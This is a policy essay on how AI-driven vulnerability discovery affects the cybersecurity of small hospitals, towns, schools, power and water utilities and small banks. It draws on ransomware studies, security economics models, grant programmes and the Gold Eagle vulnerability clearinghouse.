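A hospital can update its office computers itself, but usually only the manufacturer can change the software in a scanner or an infusion pump. Since 2023, American law has required makers of new connected devices to plan for security patches. But hospitals keep equipment for many years, so much of it predates the law. In January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration warned of serious flaws in a patient monitor made by Contec. There was no patch, so the agency told hospitals to keep the monitor off their networks. Staff who had watched patients from a central desk then had to check the monitor at the bedside, much as a water operator without remote access has to drive to the pump station.

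McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay write in a manuscript of *Hacked to Pieces?*, their study of hospital ransomware, that attackers typically use phishing or known vulnerabilities in widely used software, and that hospitals may not patch old programs often enough. Old devices are therefore probably not the main way attackers get in, and faster exploit-building threatens hospitals more than the discovery of new flaws in devices does.

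The published version of *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) is the best evidence of what ransomware attacks do to patients. The three economists matched a list of attacks with bills sent to Medicare, the American public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. The number of patients at attacked hospitals fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already admitted when an attack began, deaths in the hospital rose by 34–38%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

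In their manuscript, McGlave and colleagues studied 74 attacks on 163 hospitals from 2016 to 2021. The increase in deaths was 21% when they compared attacked hospitals with others in the same state, and 36% when they compared them with hospitals that were attacked later. The 36% increase is about one extra death per hundred Medicare patients in the hospital. They reported no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge.

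An attack harms the hospital much less than it harms the patients. McGlave and colleagues estimate that an average hospital loses about $1.5 million in revenue, or 0.66% of its yearly total, before legal or investigation costs. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million. A hospital that considers only its lost revenue (its own v, in Varian's terms) will therefore spend far less on security than its patients' safety justifies.

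Attacks on hospitals also strain other hospitals nearby. Dameff and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, studied two emergency departments in San Diego during a month-long attack on a neighbouring hospital group. The departments' average daily number of patients rose from 218 to 251, and the share who left without seeing a doctor roughly doubled, from 2.6% to 5.1%. These figures come from one attack, but a later study of California hospitals also found a temporary rise in emergency visits at nearby hospitals, according to Chief Healthcare Executive's *Cyberattacks of hospitals lead to busier emergency departments elsewhere*. In that study, the attacked hospitals took eight weeks to recover instead of three. According to TechTarget, the study had no data after 2020 and did not look at patients' health.

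McGlave and colleagues found no increase in deaths at hospitals near those attacked, even though these nearby hospitals absorbed nearly all the displaced emergency visits. Attacks hit only about 4% of American hospitals in the period studied, but affected about a quarter of regional hospital markets.

These results may not hold for rural hospitals, because the attacked hospitals in the manuscript were busier than average and less often rural. In a city, an ambulance can go to another emergency department a few minutes away, but if the only hospital in a rural county shuts its emergency department, the journey may take an hour, which matters a great deal for a stroke patient. An attack on a rural hospital may therefore be less likely than one on a city hospital but do more harm to each patient.

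Hospitals seem to do better when they spend money on security before an attack. *Proactive versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) compared security measures that American healthcare organisations adopted before a breach with those adopted after one. Early investment was associated with fewer later breaches and was more cost-effective, though it helped less when outside pressure had prompted it. Organisations that invest early may also be better run in other ways, and the study predates most hospital ransomware. Still, it suggests that the common habit Murphy and Stone describe, of waiting for an attack before spending, is expensive.

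AI vulnerability discovery should help hospitals most with software that a supplier hosts and updates. It is more likely to do harm where a device will never get a patch. An attacker can use such a device to reach other systems on the hospital's network, unless the hospital isolates it.

### When a medical supplier fails

Change Healthcare handles billing and payments between American insurers, pharmacies, clinics and hospitals. In February 2024, attackers used a stolen password to log in to one of its remote-access systems, which lacked two-factor authentication, and later locked the company's files. Change Healthcare disconnected its systems to contain the attack, and thousands of healthcare providers across the country could no longer send bills or check patients' insurance. In a survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals by the American Hospital Association, 94% reported financial harm and 74%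 reported direct effects on patient care. The hospitals assessed these effects themselves, and the association was asking for help for its members at the time.

A clinic that installed every patch on the day it came out could still have lost its income for weeks. Neighbouring clinics might take over its work after an ordinary attack, but they could not here because many of them relied on the same supplier. AI vulnerability discovery would have made little difference, since the attackers needed only a password.

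A similar failure in London affected treatment more directly. In June 2024 the ransomware gang Qilin attacked Synnovis, a laboratory company that tests blood for several large hospitals. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures. King's College Hospital's managers later reported that a patient had died during the disruption and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors. The hospitals could cut their computer connections to the laboratory, but this offered little protection because they still needed its results.

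### Local governments and schools

Towns and school districts buy most of their specialised software, such as tax, court and pupil records systems, from commercial suppliers. Few have anyone whose main job is to secure it. In a 2023 survey by CoSN, an American association of school technology leaders, 66% of districts had no full-time cybersecurity position.

The figures on incidents are hard to interpret. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that supports state and local governments, reported in 2025 that 82% of participating American school organisations had felt the effects of cyber threats over 18 months, and it counted about 9,300 confirmed incidents. But the schools had chosen to take part, and "effects" covers much more than successful break-ins.

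It also reports that attackers targeted human behaviour, for example with phishing, at least 45% more often than technical vulnerabilities. If those were the only two methods, vulnerabilities would account for about 40% of attacks at most. AI vulnerability discovery could therefore affect a large minority of attacks on schools, but a school with perfect software would still face the rest.

Who runs the software also matters. In July 2025, attackers used new flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint, a program for sharing documents, to break into more than 400 servers around the world. The flaws affected only copies that organisations ran on their own servers. A school that used Microsoft's online version did not have to do anything, while one with its own server had to install the patches and check whether anyone had already broken in.

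Online services bring their own risk. PowerSchool supplies pupil records software to thousands of school districts. In December 2024, an attacker used a stolen password to get into its customer support system and copied the records of tens of millions of pupils and teachers. PowerSchool paid a ransom, but extortionists later contacted individual districts. In November 2025, a ransomware attack disabled CodeRED, which many American towns used to send emergency alerts, so residents could have missed a flood or wildfire warning.

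Attacks can also spread through a shared contractor. In August 2019, ransomware hit more than 20 Texas local governments on the same day, after attackers broke into a company that managed computers for many of them. Like the water utilities that shared a contractor, the towns depended on one company's security rather than on each other's.

Most towns' security is best modeled as depending on their own effort for the computers they run and on their supplier's effort for everything else. AI vulnerability discovery should help with hosted software, but a town with no security staff may well patch its own servers too late to benefit.

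### Small power utilities

The United States has about 2,000 publicly owned power utilities and 900 electric cooperatives, many of them very small. They buy control equipment from large manufacturers and often share suppliers for billing and accounting. But when a manufacturer writes a patch for a utility's firewall, the utility usually has to install it.

In April 2023, Zyxel published a patch for a serious flaw in its firewalls. Sixteen days later, attackers used the flaw against 16 Danish energy companies and got into 11 of them, according to *The attack against Danish, critical infrastructure* (2023), a report by SektorCERT, a security centre that Danish utilities run together. By the end of May, attackers had broken into 22 companies. Some of the later attacks may have used zero-days.

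Several companies had not installed the April patch because they wrongly believed their supplier was doing it. Others assumed a new firewall came with the latest software, or had declined the update because the supplier charged for installing it. Customers kept their electricity and heating, partly because some companies disconnected from the internet and operated manually. SektorCERT considered the attacks a coordinated campaign against Danish infrastructure. The security company Forescout later argued that the second wave was part of indiscriminate attacks on Zyxel firewalls everywhere. If so, the companies' importance had little to do with why they were attacked in that wave.

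The same confusion about who installs patches arose in Littleton, Massachusetts. Volt Typhoon broke into the town's electricity and water utility through a firewall that an outside contractor had failed to update.

In December 2025, other attackers cut off remote contact with about 30 Polish wind and solar farms, though the farms kept generating power. The attackers did not need a software flaw, because the farms' remote-access devices did not require two-factor authentication and some of the equipment still had default passwords.

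Attacks on small utilities have more often disrupted offices than the electricity supply. Delta-Montrose Electric Association, a Colorado cooperative, lost 90% of its internal computer functions in November 2021 and could not take payments normally for weeks, but it kept supplying power. However, in 2015, attackers who got in through phishing emails cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distributors for several hours.

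An outage at one small distributor would mainly hurt its own customers, though these may include a hospital and a water plant. Losing many distributors at once could cause wider trouble because the grid connects them electrically, but breaking into one distributor's computers does not give an attacker access to another's. The weakest-link model therefore fits poorly. Each utility mostly gets the security that it or its contractor provides. AI discovery should help those with automatic updates or a contract that clearly states who installs patches. In Denmark, a firewall that updated itself within two weeks would have withstood the first wave.

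### Small banks

A few companies, called core providers, supply most small American banks with the software they use to record deposits, loans and payments. One core provider, Jack Henry, is using Google's AI to defend 7,400 institutions (Pape, 2026, *Jack Henry is using Google AI to defend 7,400 institutions*). Its rivals Fiserv and FIS have chosen OpenAI and Anthropic.

When a core provider finds a flaw in software that it runs for its customers, it can write the fix and install it on its own machines, so every customer benefits without having to do anything. This is even closer to pure best shot than a patch for curl, which each user still has to install, so AI discovery should help small organisations most in this case.

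Large banks got early access to Mythos Preview, and small ones worried about being left behind, according to American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models*. For a bank with no programmers, however, its core provider's access probably matters more than its own. Dortch's *Community Bank AI Security Readiness Guide* (2026), written for ICBA, says that small banks can't solve the problem on their own and may not have time to protect themselves if a supplier is slow to tell them about a flaw.

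A supplier may also do less about flaws than its customers want. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, argues that when many institutions share the same code or supplier, firms may spend too little on finding and disclosing flaws because most of the benefit goes to others.

In the earlier model, a defender acting alone stops adding effort once the chance of failure has fallen to c/v. Suppose a breach would cost a core provider 100 and its customer banks another 900 in total, and each unit of effort costs 1. The provider stops at a 1% chance of failure, although 0.1% would be best for the provider and banks combined. If AI halves the cost of effort, the provider stops at 0.5%, and the best level falls to 0.05%. The banks are safer than before, but their risk is still ten times what it would be if the provider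 counted their losses.

A supplier has a reason to consider its customers' losses when they can easily switch to another supplier. Small banks often can't, according to PYMNTS's *Community Banks’ Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can’t Replace* (2026). American Banker's *OCC simplifies AML rules, explores 'anticompetitive' cores* reports that consolidation among suppliers has also worried the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In September 2026, regulators proposed closer oversight of core providers, which they said sometimes gave banks little transparency (Campbell, 2026, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*). Ni (2026), in *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI*, found that small-bank executives also want standards for their suppliers.

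Banks already have an advantage over towns and water utilities here, because regulators inspect banks' most important suppliers and share the results with the banks that use them. OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026) describes these inspections and a rule that a supplier must tell affected banks as soon as possible about a security incident that seriously disrupts its services for four hours or more. A newly discovered flaw causes no disruption until somebody exploits it, so the rule doesn't give banks the early warning that Dortch wants.

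A core provider also cannot protect everything, because a bank still has its own laptops, email and firewalls. The OCC reports that attackers continue to exploit publicly known vulnerabilities and weak authentication at banks and their suppliers, and to use phishing and stolen passwords. New York's financial regulator responded to AI in May 2026 by advising firms to patch faster and coordinate more closely with suppliers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026).

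Attacks on these systems are becoming affordable. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that each attempt at a full attack costs $5,000 to $10,000 in computing with Mythos Preview, about a fifth of that with other leading models, and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest. A cheap model may need many more attempts or never succeed. Even so, a bank with a few thousand customers holds enough money to justify an attempt at any of these prices.

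Supervision also takes up staff time that a bank could spend on patching. The European Central Bank (ECB) asked banks to submit plans for defending against AI-enabled attacks by 31 October 2026, including a review of the outside software they rely on, according to Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans*. In the same letter, the ECB postponed an annual technology questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 (ECB, 2026). The ECB directly supervises mainly large banks, but paperwork is a greater burden for small ones. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, wants American oversight to vary with a bank's size and complexity, according to Campbell's *Bowman* (2026). Lighter supervision of small banks would do little harm to the security of the software they rent, as long as regulators watched the core providers closely.

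Relying on a few suppliers also means that one breach can affect many organizations at once. Suppose 1,000 small banks each run their own core software and each has a 2% chance of a breach in any year. About 20 suffer one in an average year, and other banks can serve many of their customers in the meantime. If all 1,000 instead rent from one provider with a 0.2% chance of a breach, the average falls to two banks a year. But all 1,000 would be breached together, about once in 500 years, and none could serve another's customers. Better flaw-finding at the provider can make such a breach less likely but not less severe.

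## Would subsidies for small defenders work?

A small bank gets much of its security from its core banking provider, but a town that runs its own servers has to pay for most of its security work itself or leave it undone. A government, a richer partner or an AI company could pay instead. How much they should pay depends on who else is harmed when a small defender's security fails.

### How large a subsidy would have to be

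In the weakest-link version of the two-defender example, only help for the small defender can raise reliability above 0.80, so subsidising the large one achieves nothing.

Varian's condition for the best joint outcome gives the size of the subsidy. In the example, the chance of failure should fall to the two defenders' combined cost per unit of effort divided by their combined stake, or 3/110. Left to itself, the small defender stops when the chance of failure has fallen to c/v. With v = 10, it will go all the way only if

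c = 10 × 3/110 ≈ 0.27

The small defender's actual cost is 2 per unit of effort, so the subsidy has to cover 86% of what it spends on security. At the best level of effort, 3.60 units, the subsidy is about 6.2. The large defender's payoff rises by 15.3, so it would still gain about 9.1 if it paid the whole subsidy.

A payment made only if the small defender does the extra work would cost less than a percentage subsidy. The small defender loses only about 2.3 by raising its effort from 1.61 to 3.60 at its own expense, so a payment slightly above that could get the same security. The percentage subsidy costs nearly three times as much because it also pays for work the small defender would have done anyway. But someone has to check that the extra work was done, which is easy for a new firewall and hard for a promise to install patches promptly.

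If the two defenders aren't connected and nobody else depends on the small one, the same subsidy wastes money, because it buys extra work that costs 4.0 and is worth 1.7 to the small defender.

Few small defenders are so self-contained, though. If a failure costs the defender v and costs outsiders a further E, the right subsidy for an unconnected defender is

E/(v + E)

which is the share of the total loss that falls on other people. For hospitals this share is large. If an attack costs a hospital the $1.5 million in revenue that McGlave and her colleagues estimate, and causes one extra death, valued at $10 million or more, the formula gives a subsidy of at least 87%. So a hospital can deserve as large a subsidy as the small defender in the weakest-link example, even if an intruder could never get from its network to anyone else's.

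Varian's model has no budgets, and adding one strengthens the case for subsidies. Suppose the small defender can spend only 2 on security this year. It can afford one unit of effort, which gives a reliability of 0.63, but it wants 0.80. A subsidy of half its costs lets it afford two units, which raises its reliability to 0.86.

### Fines and minimum standards

Varian considers penalties instead of subsidies. Under total effort, he would fine whichever party can do the work most cheaply, and set the fine equal to the other party's loss. In the example, the large defender would owe 10 whenever the system failed. It would then act as if it had 110 at stake and raise reliability to 0.991, the best level for the two defenders combined.

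If the fine goes to the other party as compensation, that party loses nothing when the system fails, so it makes no effort. This does no harm when the system depends on total effort, because the party with lower costs should be doing the work anyway. When the system depends on its weakest link, that lack of effort would bring down the whole system.

Varian's solution for the weakest-link case is a negligence standard. A court sets a level of care, and if the system fails, a party has to pay for the other's loss only if it fell short of that level. In the example, the standard would be 3.60 units of effort. A small defender that stayed at 1.61 would have a 20% chance of owing 100, while meeting the standard would cost it only about 4 more, so it would comply. Varian adds that the standard gives everyone a level to aim for, which should help with the coordination problem that the large groups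 in Weber's experiments failed to solve.

All this assumes that the small defender can pay. Meeting the standard costs 7.2 in total, which a defender with a budget of 2 can't afford, and a court can't collect 100 from an organisation that doesn't have it. Even if it could afford the work, a defender that could never pay more than about 21 in damages would do better to ignore the standard and risk being held liable. When the defender is a town's water utility, the residents whose water had failed would also be paying the damages.

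But a standard and a subsidy can work together. If the subsidy covers 86% of the cost, the small defender pays only about 1.0 to meet the standard, and the standard ensures that it spends the money on the required work. A fine alone mainly suits organisations that could afford better security but have chosen not to buy it.

American water regulation shows how hard it is to impose a standard. In 2023, the EPA issued a memo to extend existing rules to cybersecurity, but withdrew it after industry opposition and legal challenges, as Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky recount in CyberScoop. Many small systems are also outside the EPA's authority. Belfer Center's *It's Time to Regulate Water and Wastewater Cybersecurity* argues for rules, but acknowledges that at many utilities one or two people look after all the computers. In the power sector, APPA, the trade association for small utilities, objects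 in *Grid Security* (2026) that a proposed federal duty to report incidents within 72 hours is too broad for small distributors.

### Free AI tools

AI companies can subsidise defenders by giving them tools. The largest such programme is Project Glasswing, for which Anthropic committed up to $100 million of model use. About 50 partners got access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and in June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). The second group included power, water and healthcare organisations.

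Few of these partners were probably small. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access, and Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many of the newcomers maintain software that other organisations rely on. Choosing such partners makes sense for a best-shot task, but utilities still have to install the fixes.

Access has since become easier. Anthropic lets security professionals apply to use its models without some of the safeguards against misuse, and offers its partners' scanning tools to qualifying customers' security teams on request. It also opened Fable 5.2 to general use and invited organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, November 2026). But a utility with only one operator has no security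 team to submit these applications or request the scanning tools.

Volunteer maintainers get more from these programmes because they have code to fix. Anthropic scans their projects and supports Alpha-Omega, which helps them sort through bug reports. OpenAI's Patch the Planet and Google's patching service also supply engineers' time, which probably helps an overloaded volunteer more than another free scan.

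Operators have much less use for a scanner because they can't repair the code they run. If an AI system found 40 flaws in a water utility's pump controller, the utility could report them to the manufacturer and wait. The utility would benefit if the findings persuaded it to move the controller behind a gateway, but it should do that anyway.

A general AI assistant could be more helpful, for example by explaining an advisory or helping to list the utility's equipment. Someone would still have to ask the right questions and decide whether to change a setting on a working plant, so gifts that include help from people are more promising. Microsoft's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* describes a pilot in which the Cyber Readiness Institute offered free training to up to 200 small and medium-sized water utilities over two years, with coaches who regularly met a designated employee at each. The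 pilot could reach at most 0.4% of American community water systems, and each utility still had to find an employee with time for the meetings.

The attacks of July 2026 prompted more help of this kind. Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot in Texas that began on 31 August, gives water utilities free security services from governments and companies (FDD, *7 Ways the U.S. Is Trying To Defend Its Water System*, 2026). By November, a new group was helping utilities in 26 states (Geller, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*, 2026).

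### Grants to states and towns

The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program is the largest American test of cash subsidies for security at small public bodies. Congress created it in 2021 and authorised $1 billion over four years. States apply for the money and must pass at least 80% of it to local governments, with part of that reserved for rural communities.

GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), an audit by Congress's watchdog, found that 54 of the 56 eligible states and territories applied for funding for 2022, and 55 for 2023. Congress had authorised $600 million for the first two years, but by August 2024 the programme had provided about $172 million to 33 states and territories. States could apply before choosing their projects, and the government held the money until they had chosen them.

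The $172 million paid for 839 projects, an average of about $205,000 each. The projects included hiring contractors, replacing equipment and setting up two-factor authentication. But the United States has roughly 90,000 local governments. If they had shared 80% of the programme's money equally, each would have received about $2,200 a year. That might pay for two-factor authentication in a small town hall, but not for anyone to run it.

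From 2023, the government also required funded projects to work towards a list of good practices within four years, such as keeping backups, banning default passwords and retiring unsupported internet-accessible equipment. These practices would have addressed the main weaknesses that attackers used against water systems in July 2026. However, Tisdale argued in her testimony that the programme "excludes by design" rural water utilities. One reason is that many of them belong to non-profit associations, which don't count as local governments under the programme's rules.

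GAO found that the agencies had followed the law in choosing projects and that the seven applicants it examined were eligible. State officials mostly liked the programme. But GAO did not test whether the projects had prevented any break-ins, so its audit can't show whether the money was well spent. Government Technology mentions a separate review that found most state and local governments still short of recommended security goals. They might have been further behind without the grants.

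Recipients also had to pay a share of the costs, which StateScoop notes grew each year. For a single applicant it went from 10% in the first year to 40% in the last. If the small defender in the example had received these grants, it would have chosen the following levels of security:

| Year | Amount authorised | Recipient's share of cost | Small defender's cost per unit | Reliability it chooses |
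|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $200 million | 10% | 0.2 | 0.98 |
| 2023 | $400 million | 20% | 0.4 | 0.96 |
| 2024 | $300 million | 30% | 0.6 | 0.94 |
| 2025 | $100 million | 40% | 0.8 | 0.92 |
| No grant | – | 100% | 2.0 | 0.80 |

The first two years come close to the 0.973 that would be best for both defenders. By the last year, the small defender is four times as likely to fail as in the first. The real programme could waive the recipient's share for economic hardship, but applicants had to demonstrate the hardship, which meant more paperwork.

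The programme has since lapsed twice. It expired in September 2025, a few weeks after a last funding round of about $92 million. Congress revived its legal authority in November, but officials were still waiting for new money, according to StateTech's *Congress Revives State and Local Cyber Grants, But Funding Remains Unclear* (2025). The authority lapsed again at the end of January 2026, as MeriTalk's *Partial Shutdown Aftermath* reported. The House has advanced a bill to fund the programme until 2033, but it stalled in the Senate, according to Quinlan's *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO’s congressional priorities* (2026). In June a coalition of state and local associations asked for $300 million for a single year. StateTech's *States to Congress*, published on 2 November 2026, reported that state technology leaders were still asking Congress to renew the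 programme.

The rules on spending existing grants changed as well. For a time, recipients could not use grant money to buy anything from MS-ISAC, a security organisation that serves state and local governments. SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026) reports that in mid-2026 the government allowed them to buy individual services but not memberships that bundle several, because it couldn't judge whether a bundle's price was reasonable. CIS's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* later announced that grants could pay for membership too. These changes most hurt small towns that want to buy a ready-made service instead of managing their own project.

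### Grants to small power utilities

The Energy Department runs a separate programme to help rural, municipal and small private electric utilities protect against, detect, respond to and recover from attacks (Department of Energy, *Rural and Municipal Utilities Play Critical Role in America's Energy Security*, 2022). The programme has $250 million, according to *Cybersecurity for Smaller Utilities* (Ditto, 2024), a guest article for a security company.

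If the money were split equally among the country's roughly 2,900 publicly owned and cooperative power utilities, each would get about $86,000 over the programme's five years, or $17,000 a year. That is nearly eight times the yearly amount per local government under the state and local programme. The utilities are also more alike than a school district and a county court are, so the same advice can serve many of them.

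The programme combines grants with technical assistance, and in 2023 it added a prize competition, announced in *New Prize Supports Rural and Municipal Utilities in Strengthening Cybersecurity Posture* (Cox, 2023). Technical assistance helps because a utility without a specialist may not know what to buy with a cash grant. A prize is more doubtful, since a utility needs spare staff time to compete for one.

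Congress has to renew this programme too. Rep. Jennifer McClellan's office (2026) announced a bipartisan bill in February to extend and strengthen it. Tisdale complains that nobody has created a version of the Energy Department's model for the water sector. The closest thing is a $9 million round of EPA grants, which covers natural hazards as well as cyberattacks and is meant for midsize and larger water systems.

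### Three problems with grants

Security costs continue after a grant runs out. Suppose a town gets a $50,000 grant, spends $30,000 on a gateway for its pump controllers, and pays $8,000 a year for support and updates. The money lasts two and a half years. If the town then stops paying, it has an unpatched device facing the internet, like the firewalls that attackers took over through PHP2Shell. AI discovery makes this more dangerous because attackers can learn about more flaws after the updates stop.

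Officials from three states told GAO that Congress should renew the programme, while others planned to continue their projects with other money. Renewal would help, but so would choosing better projects. A one-off grant suits a change that reduces later work, such as replacing a controller that will never get a patch or moving from a town's own server to a hosted service. It is less suited to a monitoring contract, which protects the town only while the funding lasts.

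Applying for grants also takes staff. Smaller governments are likely to lack people who know how to write applications, according to GAO's *Federal Grants*, an audit that Murakami (2023) covered in *These federal grants could help shore up your cyberdefences*. The audit found that federal programmes had awarded at least $827 million for state and local cybersecurity from 2019 to 2022. Even some state officials told GAO that they had inexperienced grant managers and high turnover. On 8 August 2025, a week before applications were due for the last round of the state and local programme, Ashworth (2025) was still describing the money as recently available in *DHS Provides $92M for State, Local Cybersecurity Program*.

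If applying and reporting take 60 hours at $50 an hour, the $3,000 cost hardly matters for a $200,000 project, but it is more than the $2,200 a town would get from an equal split. Small grants to individual towns therefore make little sense. The state would do better to apply once and buy the same thing for hundreds of towns, which the programme allowed if the towns agreed.

Money isn't always the only obstacle. An article in CyberScoop points out that small utilities' purchases go through an approval process that wasn't designed with cybersecurity in mind. WaterISAC's *Cyber Resilience* argues that more funding won't be enough unless operators can get basic security tools quickly and easily.

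Finally, a grant can replace money that the recipient would have spent anyway. In the example, the small defender wants 1.61 units of effort in total. If a donor spends 2 to give it one unit, the defender cuts its own effort to 0.61 and reliability stays at 0.80, so the donor gets no extra security for the money. A matching grant avoids this because it makes each additional unit cheaper, so the defender wants more.

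But the defender with a budget of 2 could afford only one unit. A free unit lets it reach the 1.61 units it wanted, and reliability rises from 0.63 to 0.80. So matching rules make sense for a county that has money but would rather spend it on roads. For a utility with a part-time helper and an empty budget, they mainly determine whether it can take part. Requiring a 40% match from both is wrong for the utility unless it can easily get the hardship waiver.

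### The October 2026 plan for water

In October 2026, Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky proposed a five-part federal plan for water systems. It would strengthen large utilities' defences, give smaller ones hands-on help, and provide federal support for both. They argue that the country's roughly 450 large and 4,500 medium-sized systems have not adopted the advanced protections common in aviation or finance, and that small systems lack the money, staff and expertise for even ordinary protections. They consider the Texas pilot and the bills before Congress well intentioned, but think these efforts don't address the underlying causes.

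The split between large and small utilities makes economic sense. The larger systems supply most of the population, so money spent there protects the most people, and a large utility can usually afford to meet a standard. But most water systems aren't connected to each other, so better security at the large ones doesn't protect a town like Braham, and may even make it a more attractive target. Small systems need their own share of the money, though they lack "hands-on help" more than cash.

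Some of that help could come from circuit riders, advisers who travel from one rural utility to the next. The Department of Agriculture already pays for them to advise on other matters. AWWA, the water utilities' association, asked Congress in August to extend the program to cybersecurity, and Tisdale made a similar recommendation in May.

The most generous proposal in Congress is the Water Cyber Shield Act, introduced by Senators Klobuchar and Schiff, which would combine $600 million a year with tiered standards. TechRadar's *Is the new Water Cyber Shield Act too little, too late* asked experts whether it would be enough. An equal split among the nearly 49,500 community water systems would give each about $12,000 a year, so eight utilities would have to share one specialist at $100,000.

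## Would a vulnerability clearinghouse help small defenders?

Even with a share of a specialist's time, a small utility would struggle to keep up with newly published vulnerabilities. The public CVE catalogue gained 88,601 entries in roughly the first ten months of 2026, or about 290 a day. Spending one minute on each would take nearly five hours a day, and very few would concern the utility's own equipment. A clearinghouse is a central body that collects, checks, ranks and distributes vulnerability findings, so that thousands of organisations don't each have to do the same work.

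### What a clearinghouse does

Suppose five companies run AI tools over the same free networking library and find the same flaw. The library's maintainer would normally get five reports, worded differently, and have to work out that they describe one mistake. A clearinghouse compares the lines of code and triggering inputs in the reports, then merges the reports into one. It can also prevent duplicates by asking companies what they plan to scan, which American officials call "deconflicting". If ten companies each choose ten of 100 important programs at random, they will cover about 65. With the same effort, they could cover all 100 if a coordinator divided up the list.

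The clearinghouse then confirms that the flaw is real, for example by running the triggering input against the latest version of the program. If someone had done this before Anthropic's scanning service contacted curl in November, the maintainers would have received five vulnerability reports instead of 45.

The clearinghouse needs to rank confirmed flaws by how many organisations run the program, whether attackers can reach it from the internet and whether they can automate the attack. It then agrees on a disclosure date with the maintainer. In its existing disclosure process, CISA sometimes also arranges time for users to test and install the fix before the flaw becomes public.

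Telling everyone affected can be the hardest step, because few makers of commercial products document the open-source code they use. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* cites the 2021 attacks on Log4j, a free logging tool. CISA and private companies needed months to find and fix the products that contained it.

A clearinghouse's work is a best-shot task, because one good check of a flaw is enough for everybody. But no small defender would pay for it alone. Suppose a clearinghouse costs $20 million a year and saves each of the 49,500 American community water systems $1,000 of staff time. The total saving is $49.5 million, but each utility saves only $1,000, so a government or an industry association has to pay for it.

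Checking vulnerability reports would be a large job even if a clearinghouse did it only once for everyone. GitHub was receiving more than 3,000 private vulnerability reports a week in May 2026. Robinson gave a range of two to eight hours per report for open-source maintainers, and at that rate checking 3,000 a week would take 150 to 600 full-time people. AI could do much of the checking, but a clearinghouse with a few dozen analysts would still have to choose its cases carefully.

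### Gold Eagle

On 14 July 2026, the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse meant to coordinate scanning, validate findings and prioritise repairs across open-source software and critical infrastructure.

Gold Eagle's legal basis is an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse in "voluntary collaboration" with AI companies and infrastructure operators, after consulting the national cyber director, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA). A later president could revoke the order. As SC Media points out, Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and cannot direct companies to fix flaws.

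The order contains no budget, and the White House described Gold Eagle as using the government's "existing authorities and resources". The order directs the budget office to look for grant money for applicants developing AI vulnerability detection, but it doesn't direct the office to look for money for installing patches, the stage where small operators fall behind.

The Treasury manages Gold Eagle, and CISA and the Pentagon contribute. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC, helped build the platform that receives reports. Officials said a team of government and industry engineers would rank and fix the flaws, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

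Few members are publicly known. The law firm briefing *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse*, from Paul Hastings, noted after the launch that the participating private companies were not publicly known. SC Media expected Anthropic to take part. WaterISAC, through which water utilities share security information, has confirmed its own participation.

The results are even less clear. The White House announced in July that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and prioritise reports, but it gave no numbers. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was still uncertain how much value the programme would create. The government appears to have published no count of the flaws that Gold Eagle has confirmed or helped to patch.

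Gold Eagle also depends on a 2015 law that protects companies from some lawsuits and regulatory action when they share information about threats. A senior official told reporters that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if the law weren't renewed. The law lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025 and was due to expire again on 30 September 2026. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, advises participants who are unsure of their protection to consult lawyers. A large bank can do that easily, but a town's water department may decide that taking part isn't worth the legal bill.

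### "All that glitters is not patched"

Katie Moussouris co-wrote the international standards on handling vulnerability reports and runs Luta Security, which advises organisations on the subject. She published her criticism in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* three days after the launch. Her main objection is that finding flaws was never the bottleneck, because organisations lack the procedures to investigate a report, assign it to someone and follow it through to a fix. She compares a disclosure programme without such procedures to "an organism without a digestive system".

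Moussouris also doubts that Gold Eagle can do much to prevent duplicate work. It can coordinate only its own participants, and other researchers will keep scanning what they like and writing directly to maintainers. She expects the participants to save some computing time and little more. She may be too pessimistic. In the example above, ten cooperating companies cover 35 more programs than they would otherwise, whatever outsiders do. A coordinator could also steer them towards products that few defenders examine, such as pump controllers.

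Her third objection is that no single patching order from a central body can be right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. She argues that at least two of the four criteria in CISA's 2026 patching directive depend on the organisation. For example, a flaw in a remote-access program is urgent for a utility that has put the program online and much less urgent for one that hasn't.

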